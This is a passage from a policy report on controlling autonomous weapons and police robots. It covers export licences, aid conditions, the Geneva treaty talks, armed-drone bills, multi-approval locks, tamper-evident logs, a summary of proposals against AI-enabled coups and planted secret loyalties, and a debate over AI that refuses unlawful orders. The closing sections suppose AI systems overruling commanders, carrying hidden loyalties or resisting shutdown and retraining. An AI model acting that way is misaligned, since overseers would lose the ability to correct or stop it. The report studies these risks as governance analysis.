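### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more leverage over the Israeli army because it ran the servers. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the army's Unit 8200 kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September it announced it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

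Microsoft said it reached this decision without reading the customer's data. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. A parliamentary committee or regulator could ask a supplier for the same kind of records without demanding any intelligence, and even the amount of storage a unit buys may be revealing.

The withdrawal came late, because the unit had used the system since 2022. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft reached a different result only after journalists with inside sources reported on the system. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the surveillance may hardly have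 been interrupted. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

Israel is a modest customer for Microsoft and has little power over it, whereas Anthropic was defying its own government, which could threaten its contracts with other businesses. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer hoping that a supplier will refuse should probably look first at foreign suppliers.

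### Export licences

Most arms-producing countries require a licence to export weapons and military parts, and some also license military services, as the United States did for Vectus's work in Haiti. The exporting state can attach conditions, demand to know who will use the goods, and suspend the licence if the buyer breaks its commitments.

Canada used export controls to put pressure on Turkey. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish remotely piloted drone, carried a camera and targeting system made by a company in Ontario. In October 2020, after reports that Azerbaijan was using these drones in its war with Armenia, Canada suspended export permits for the system. An investigation confirmed the reports, and in April 2021 Canada cancelled 29 permits because Turkey had not kept its assurances about who would use the equipment. The ban produced an official finding about where the exported parts had gone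 and forced Turkey to develop its own system, but a Turkish company was already testing a replacement, and drone production continued. Canada began to allow exports again in January 2024.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids its members to export weapons that they know will be used to attack civilians. They must also refuse an export if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of human-rights law, so the treaty can apply to weapons for police as well as armies. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. The treaty does not cover software that picks out people for arrest. European Union rules from 2021 partly fill that gap by letting governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that may be meant for internal repression.

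Licensing works badly for consumer electronics. The minicomputer in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is sold to robot makers and hobbyists. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and Western governments restricted exports of most electronics, but small boards are easy to buy through resellers in other countries. Boards for all of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia launched in September 2025 would fit in a van. Serial numbers can still help investigators, because the manufacturer may be able to identify the distributor that bought a board. The licensing authority can then penalise the reseller, which makes the parts more expensive and slower to obtain.

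### Conditions on security aid

Foreign donors can withhold aid from security forces that abuse civilians. Under two American statutes known as the Leahy laws, the State Department and the Pentagon may not assist a unit of a foreign security force if they have credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. Aid can resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. This gives the government a reason to investigate its own forces, which a complete ban on aid would not.

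The laws apply to aid but not to purchases, so they do not cover Haiti's contractors if Haiti pays for them from its own budget. They also require evidence about a particular unit, which is a problem when software links several units. If one unit runs the software that draws up a target list, a second approves the names and a third drops the bombs, barring the third from aid does not change how targets are listed or approved.

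A bigger weakness is that the donor's own diplomats decide whether a unit loses aid. In April 2024 the State Department said that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza. It accepted that Israel had dealt properly with four of the cases, and in August it said the same of the fifth, so none lost American aid. The department may have been right about each case, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to check.

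Outsiders can still start the process, because the State Department must have a way to receive information from them. A bereaved family or a local rights group should give the date, the place, the victims' names and, most importantly, the unit involved. In Haiti the unit is the hardest of these to establish, because the authorities have not made clear who operates the drones.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

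The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each regulating one category of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). It has five protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers.

The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Requiring many people's agreement protects civilians when a government wants to use force, but here it makes weapons harder to restrict, even when most states want to restrict them. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a treaty, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time.

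In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). As the group's final session ended, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The experts still agreed on a text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the text left out some of the progress they had made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

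Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a new protocol within 2027. A Peruvian ambassador proposed a slower version that would finish in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, a day longer than planned, and did not authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the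 Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The group will be writing the rules themselves for the first time, but any one of the 128 members can still prevent them from becoming law.

The United States and Russia are the most prominent opponents of a binding treaty. India and Turkey agree with the United States that guidelines would be better, according to Le Poidevin. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including Israel. At the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The number that would sign a treaty could be much smaller, because a state that is open to negotiations may not be willing to ratify one.

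### The case against binding rules

Opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, which nobody disputes. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell a bus from a tank breaks the existing rules, however the weapon is guided. These opponents think states should use guidelines and good practice to apply those rules better before writing new ones.

They also worry about fixing a definition while the technology is changing. A broad ban might cover defensive guns like Phalanx, or rule out weapons that would hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier does. Russia insists that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. These objections reflect a practical fear that law-abiding armies would give up a capability that their enemies secretly kept. A ban would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors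 can count, because a semi-autonomous drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a line in a settings file.

The argument about cheating is the strongest. The argument that existing law is enough leaves out the difficulty of proving violations. The laws of war forbid certain attacks, but they don't limit how large an area a weapon may search unsupervised or specify what it must record.

Experience with landmines suggests that a ban without the major powers can still change how states behave, including some that never join, but that members may abandon it when they feel threatened. When states failed to agree within the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines, some of them negotiated a ban outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did. Legal trade in the mines almost ended, and the United States largely stopped using them for decades. But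 between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

### Police use

The CCW covers only armed conflict, which is its most important limit for a government's own citizens. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amended text excludes "internal disturbances and tensions", such as riots. A protocol with the same scope would apply to an autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia but not to an identical one flown by police over a demonstration.

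Other weapons treaties have left similar gaps. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. A government can also influence which rules apply by denying that there is an armed conflict at home, or by declaring one at sea, as the Trump administration did with the drug boats.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies in peace as well as war. *A Hazard to Human Rights* argues that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to protest as well as the right to life, and would treat people as data. The group wants the treaty to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. It warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the conference, that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The UN human rights chief,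 Volker Türk, has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards. The words "in practice" matter because a drone programmed to look for vehicles also kills the people inside them.

States could adopt such a treaty through either the CCW or the UN General Assembly. The CCW's 2001 amendment lets members give a new protocol a wider scope, but all of them would have to agree. In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a treaty. States used the Assembly in 2013 to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it.

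Human-rights law already restricts police far more than the laws of war restrict soldiers, so a sceptic could argue that a treaty is least necessary for policing. Including the police would also give more governments a reason to oppose it. But human-rights law protects people only if someone enforces it, and the countries where police are most likely to misuse autonomous weapons tend to have the weakest courts. Even the broadest version of the treaty would not have covered the drones in Haiti, because people fly them.

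Legislators have time to influence the outcome during the expert group's two years. They can ask their foreign ministry what instructions it gave its delegation in November, and whether it will propose that the new rules apply to police.

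## Write the rules and build the controls before deployment

A treaty that covers police is years away at best, but legislatures and city councils can restrict their own forces now. American lawmakers have debated arming police robots and drones for a decade, and their successes and mistakes show what a rule has to contain.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people. During the standoff that followed, police attached explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and detonated the explosives. This was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. A person steered the robot and chose when to detonate the explosives, so for this report's purposes it was remotely piloted. A grand jury later found the killing justified, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

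Dallas had bought its robot for bomb disposal, so nobody had voted on using an armed one. An auditor who read the equipment list the day before police armed it would have found nothing to object to.

San Francisco voted in advance on whether police could use robots to kill because a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for using it. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives if lives were at stake and there was no alternative (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). Only a few senior officers could authorise their use. After a week of protests, the board reversed its decision and banned robots from using deadly force, making San Francisco the first city to do so.

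The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had opposed the policy because of mission creep, in which police start using equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday work. It cited Predator drones, which were built for the military and later flown over protests. San Francisco police have since expanded their use of unarmed drones, from about 350 flights in 2024 (about 29 a month) to more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026 (about 700 a month), according to Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*. The English version, *EFF to San Francisco Police*, describes this expansion as outpacing the department's written policy and evading local and state oversight. Voters had made the expansion easier in March 2024 by letting police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors.

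By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had federal waivers for programmes that send drones to emergencies, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). None of these drones carries a weapon, but an agency that already has the aircraft, pilots and control room needs only an attachment to arm them.

### The "less lethal" loophole

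North Dakota passed one of the first laws on armed police drones in 2015. Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, drafted the bill to require warrants for drone searches and ban all weapons on police drones. A committee then let a lobbyist for the North Dakota Peace Officers' Association amend it to ban only lethal weapons. Becker told a hearing that he would have preferred "a nice, red line". Balloon Juice's blog post *Just what we needed* lists rubber bullets, pepper spray, tear gas, sound cannons and Tasers among the weapons police could still use.

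The amended law does not mention these weapons, as the ACLU pointed out, so a police chief can buy one just as if the law expressly permitted it. By then, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had banned armed drones outright.

"Less lethal" weapons can kill, and they are the weapons a government is most likely to use on a crowd. The ACLU of Massachusetts noted that a South African company was offering mining firms a drone that shoots plastic munitions, for use during labor strikes. A ban limited to lethal weapons would not stop police from using that drone.

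California's legislature tried to close the gap in 2024 with AB 2681, which would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. The bill deliberately made no exception for police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He wanted police to still be able to use robots with less-lethal weapons, for example to force out armed suspects who had barricaded themselves in. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) observed that this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

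### The federal limit and the bills to relax it

Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law prohibits flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. The law defines a weapon as dangerous if it can readily cause death or serious injury, which leaves room to dispute whether a Taser qualifies. The penalty is at most $25,000 per violation. The law does not cover ground robots, so it would not have applied to the one used in Dallas.

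This limit lets one official block armed police drones, and Congress is considering how that official should use the power. In May 2025 Troy Nehls, a Texas congressman and former sheriff, proposed an FAA trial of "deescalation" drones for police facing an active shooter. The drones could carry speakers, strobe lights and devices that emit distracting sounds, but no weapons, and the bill reaffirmed section 363 (McNabb, 2025, *Congress Targets Active Shooter Situations with New Deescalation Drone Bill*).

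The 2026 version keeps the name but defines a de-escalation drone as one that carries at least one non-lethal weapon, "such as a taser". It would also require the FAA to create a faster approval process for SWAT teams, the police units that handle armed standoffs. Nehls and a Democratic colleague introduced it in the House, and Senator Jim Justice introduced it in the Senate. A legislator who supported the first bill because it excluded weapons should therefore read the definitions in the second before signing on.

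### The police case

The Office of Senator Jim Justice argues that armed drones could protect officers, hostages, bystanders and even the suspect, since an officer who is out of danger has less reason to shoot. Robots have already done dangerous work for officers. In Los Angeles County in 2016, a robot with a claw took a gun from an armed suspect. In Dallas, police used a robot against a sniper who had killed five people and might have killed any officer who approached him.

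Supporters can also say that events so far have not justified the fears. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told the Associated Press that police departments had declined to buy several products that companies had developed for them, including explosives for ending standoffs.

The ACLU's main objection is that drones make it too easy to use force. A 2024 case in Lubbock, Texas, offers some support for this. A police robot sprayed tear gas into a room to drive out a barricaded suspect, and when he ran, its operators drove it on top of him and pinned him down. They may have avoided a shooting, or used more force than officers would have by hand.

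Under the law-enforcement standard, lethal force has to be necessary to protect life. An operator at a safe distance cannot claim to have feared for his own life, and if the suspect is alone and surrounded, police can often wait. The Dallas killing is defensible only if the sniper still endangered other people, or if police could not wait for some other reason.

Records could settle part of this dispute. If police are right, injuries per standoff should fall after a department acquires armed drones, and if the ACLU is right, a larger share of standoffs should end with police using force. A council could require the department to report both figures for the three years before any trial of the drones and for each year of the trial.

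Much less evidence supports school drones. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that distract a gunman, crash into him or spray him with irritant. EFF objects that the online demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone may hit children running behind it.

### How to draft the ban

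Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from armed police robots. The claim leaves out the state bans and the federal limit, but it is nearly true for ground robots.

Until legislatures act, manufacturers largely decide how their robots and drones may be used. Boston Dynamics, which makes the best-known robot dog, says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms one, and it and five other companies pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their robots. But Common Dreams (2022) reported that Ghost Robotics had already built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. Skydio supplies drones to many police forces, including Las Vegas's. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it was "misguided" for a company to forbid particular uses of its drones. He was answering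 a question about the military, but the same reasoning would apply to police.

In June 2026 EFF asked for rules that cover both drones and ground robots, forbid using either to cause bodily harm, including through less-lethal force, and bar cities and states from acquiring armed ones. Police could keep machines with several uses but could not use them to hurt people. The ban on acquisition is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check what equipment police have more easily than how an operator intends to use it. The ban on harm is also needed, because a ban on acquisition would not have prevented the Dallas killing.

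A 2021 New York City bill would have banned armed police robots and any use of a robot "substantially likely" to cause death or serious injury, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). Because the second ban depends on the robot's effect, it covers improvised weapons such as a bomb taped to an unarmed machine, though it might not cover the pinning in Lubbock.

The most detailed attempt to write such rules is a Massachusetts bill, H.5444, which passed the state House by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. In July it was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), treats drones and ground robots alike and counts irritants and kinetic projectiles as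 weapons. Police could operate an armed robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat to life, or for related training. The bill would also forbid anyone, including an officer on duty, to restrain a person with a robot, so it would cover a case like the one in Lubbock.

The bill's exceptions need more work. Police who set off a charge beside a suspect could say they were demolishing a wall. The training exception refers to itself where it apparently should refer to bomb disposal, so it may not cover practice with the robots police use most. The warrant rule applies only to armed robots, not to ordinary camera drones. The bill also excludes the National Guard, which governors can send to deal with unrest.

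The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a model framework for police robots, recommends listing exactly what police may do with a robot, so that individual agencies do not decide this themselves. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal study, distinguishes four functions: first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. Permission for one should not carry over to the others. A force authorised to send a drone to a car crash would then need a new vote before flying it over a demonstration.

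| Escape | Clause that closes it |
|---|---|
| Police call the weapon less lethal | Ban any use of the machine to injure, restrain or incapacitate a person |
| Police improvise a weapon | Define the offence by the likely effect as well as by the equipment |
| A donor, contractor or private guard supplies or flies the drone | Cover everyone who possesses or operates one, however they got it |
| A trial becomes permanent | End the permission on a fixed date, and set the test of success beforehand |
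| A unit falls outside the rule | List every exempt body, and attach conditions to each exemption |
| Nobody has a reason or the money to sue | Let an injured person sue, and make the losing agency pay the legal costs |
| The recording is missing | Let the court presume that it would have supported the victim |

Massachusetts's bill has the clause on lawsuits and requires a quarterly report listing the date, target, purpose and any warrant for every use. It does not require the names of the people who approved the use or the number of people injured, which an investigator would want first.

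### Approval by several people

A rule can require several people to approve an attack. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order, and the rule requires three approvals. If they decide independently, the order passes with probability 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 16%. If all five follow one person, the probability is 30%, the same as if that person had decided alone.

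Stricter rules stop more unlawful orders but also block more lawful ones. The last column is based on the assumption that each approver independently approves a lawful order 95% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order passes, independent approvers | Unlawful order passes, all follow one person | Lawful order passes, independent approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 30% | 99.9% |
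| Four of five | 3% | 30% | 98% |
| All five | 0.2% | 30% | 77% |

Requiring four of five approvals looks like the best rule here, provided the approvers are independent. Suppose instead that three of the five work for the police chief and follow him, and two are outsiders. If the rule requires three approvals, the chief's group can supply all of them, so the order passes 30% of the time and the outsiders make no difference. If it requires four, at least one outsider must agree, and the order passes 15% of the time. The number of approvals required should therefore exceed the size of the largest group that answers to one boss.

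San Francisco's abandoned policy had the opposite structure, since any one of a few senior officers could give approval. If three such officers each have a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order, and someone who is refused can ask the next, the chance that one of them approves it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A refusal by any of them should be final unless a court or an outside body reopens the matter.

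Outsiders could include a duty judge and a member of a civilian police board. Each should see the evidence and record an answer before learning what the others decided. The Dallas standoff lasted for hours, long enough to telephone a judge. A shooting in progress doesn't leave time for that call, so a rule may need an emergency exception. An overseer should then track the share of uses that rely on the exception, because the rule has little effect if a force declares an emergency nine times out of ten.

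Engineers can build a requirement for several approvals into the weapon so that a commander cannot skip it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. To require approval from three of five people, a computer hides the release code, a, in the curve y = a + bx + cx², choosing b and c at random. It then gives each approver a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal the code, but two are compatible with every possible code. Each mission needs a new code and curve, or three approvals would unlock the weapon permanently. A technician could also defeat the lock by installing software that omits it, so a software change should need the same approvals as an attack.

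### Logs and limits

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect changes made after the event. The computer gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone alters a launch order, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The agency could still hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so a court or auditor must receive the latest hash every day and keep it.

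Such a log proves only that nobody has changed the entries, which may have been false from the start. The Kansas police chief who tracked his former girlfriend with Flock's cameras entered false reasons for his searches, and a tamper-proof log would have preserved them. An operator can also leave a flight out of the log. Numbering flights in sequence and comparing the log with battery charges and repair records help detect omissions. If an autonomous weapon sends no data back, its launch unit should log the target description, search area and software version before take-off, because the drone may not survive.

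Limits on place and time reduce the number of people an error can affect. An autonomous weapon that may search four square kilometres of a city with 15,000 residents per square kilometre could encounter 60,000 people. Limiting it to a tenth of a square kilometre reduces that to 1,500. The weapon should also disarm itself when its permission expires or when it can't confirm its location. Jammers can block satellite navigation signals, and other transmitters can fake them.

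A limit built into software lasts only as long as whoever controls the updates keeps it. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, replaced its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI needed no legislative vote because the zones had been its own policy. A legislature can make such limits a condition of lawful use and forbid anyone to remove them without its consent.

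### The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered forces much larger than a city police department. They were concerned that military AI could replace the soldiers a coup needs, and Forethought published their proposals for developers and governments.

Developers would write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave and into their government contracts. Several independent groups would try to make the models break those rules. Auditors would examine the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. Security would have to hold even against a company's own senior executives, who might otherwise remove the safeguards or plant a secret loyalty. Developers would also share information about their models' abilities and the use of their computing power, and give several independent parties access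 to the same capabilities.

Governments would require all this by law or as a condition of purchase, and both the legislature and the executive would hire people who can check that the requirements are met. Governments would also buy military AI from several suppliers and limit how much of it any one person can direct, so that no one could use it to stage a coup. That limit has to be low, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

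Buying from several suppliers prevents one company's hidden loyalty from controlling the whole force, but it also lets a government easily replace a company that refuses to drop its restrictions, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. A legislature can avoid this problem by imposing the same restrictions on every supplier.

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They expect some to survive because one person cannot remove them alone, and they argue that leaders may consider a coup only if an easy chance appears. Both are reasons to act early, while nobody knows who would benefit from a weaker rule.

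### Machines that refuse

Even with logs and approvals, a machine will carry out any order that is approved. One response is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, which would replace part of the human refusal that automation removes. Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars argued for this in 2025, calling it "law-following AI". They want AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to, and they consider this most urgent for agents that exercise government power.

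Anthropic's published constitution says Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate bids for power. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly. A takeover could fail these tests even if a captured legislature had made it legal. But the version published in January 2026 covers only Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an agency's contract should state which rules apply to the model it buys.

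The opposing view is that machines should stay under the control of authorised people. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Hegseth took a harder line when he told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

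The case for making machines obey their commanders is strong. A machine that overrules its commander on legal grounds may have misapplied the law or relied on false information planted by an enemy. If it refuses an order because it misjudged a hostage-taking, people can die. Voters can remove the people who give orders, but they have no say over how a model is trained. And if engineers train machines to resist orders the machines judge to be wrong, nobody can be sure of stopping one whose judgment is bad.

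#### Who defines "unlawful"

If the government's lawyers decide which orders are unlawful, the machine will refuse very little. The Justice Department's secret opinion held that the strikes on alleged drug boats were lawful, so a drone that relied on it would have fired. If the developer decides, a private company is interpreting public law. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they usually rule after the order has been carried out.

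A narrower answer could draw on the rules for soldiers, who cannot use obedience as a defence if the order was manifestly unlawful. The International Criminal Court's statute treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. A legislature could publish a short list of acts that a machine must always refuse, such as firing on people who have surrendered, and require doubtful cases to go to a named person. The list could have covered the boat campaign's second strike on two shipwrecked survivors, though it would not have settled whether the campaign was an armed conflict.

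Even a perfect rule can fail if the machine receives false information. If an operator describes a protester as a gunman, a system with no other source may treat the protester as one. The problem is easier to solve in benefit offices, because a rule can require specific evidence before the system issues a bill. Robodebt's software could have been programmed to block any bill that lacked fortnightly income records, which would have taken a simple check and no artificial intelligence.

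#### Whether the two aims can be combined

The law could resolve much of the conflict by treating orders to attack differently from orders to stop. A machine could refuse an unlawful attack and still obey every authorised order to hold fire or shut down. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach. Under it, Claude may object and decline, but should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist shutdown and retraining. Microsoft's draft is also compatible with this approach, because failing a task also means not carrying it out.

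A machine that can only refuse orders cannot stop a coup by others, and it will stand down if a plotter with the right credentials orders it to. Allowing it to fight back would be more dangerous, because someone could trick it into treating the lawful government as the plotter. Governments should therefore leave the defense of the constitution to human forces and keep enough of them to do it.

The other conflict is over who can retrain the machine. If the defence ministry can do it alone, it can remove a refusal in the next update, but if nobody can, the machine's mistakes can't be corrected. The rules should allow changes to the machine but require several independent approvals, including one from outside the executive, for any change to what it refuses to do.

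Before buying such a system, a government should test it with several hundred unlawful orders, some disguised as routine ones, along with lawful orders. It should report how often the system obeyed the unlawful orders and how often it refused the lawful ones. Once the system is in service, every refusal should be logged and reported to an outside inspector the same day, with the name of the person who gave the order.
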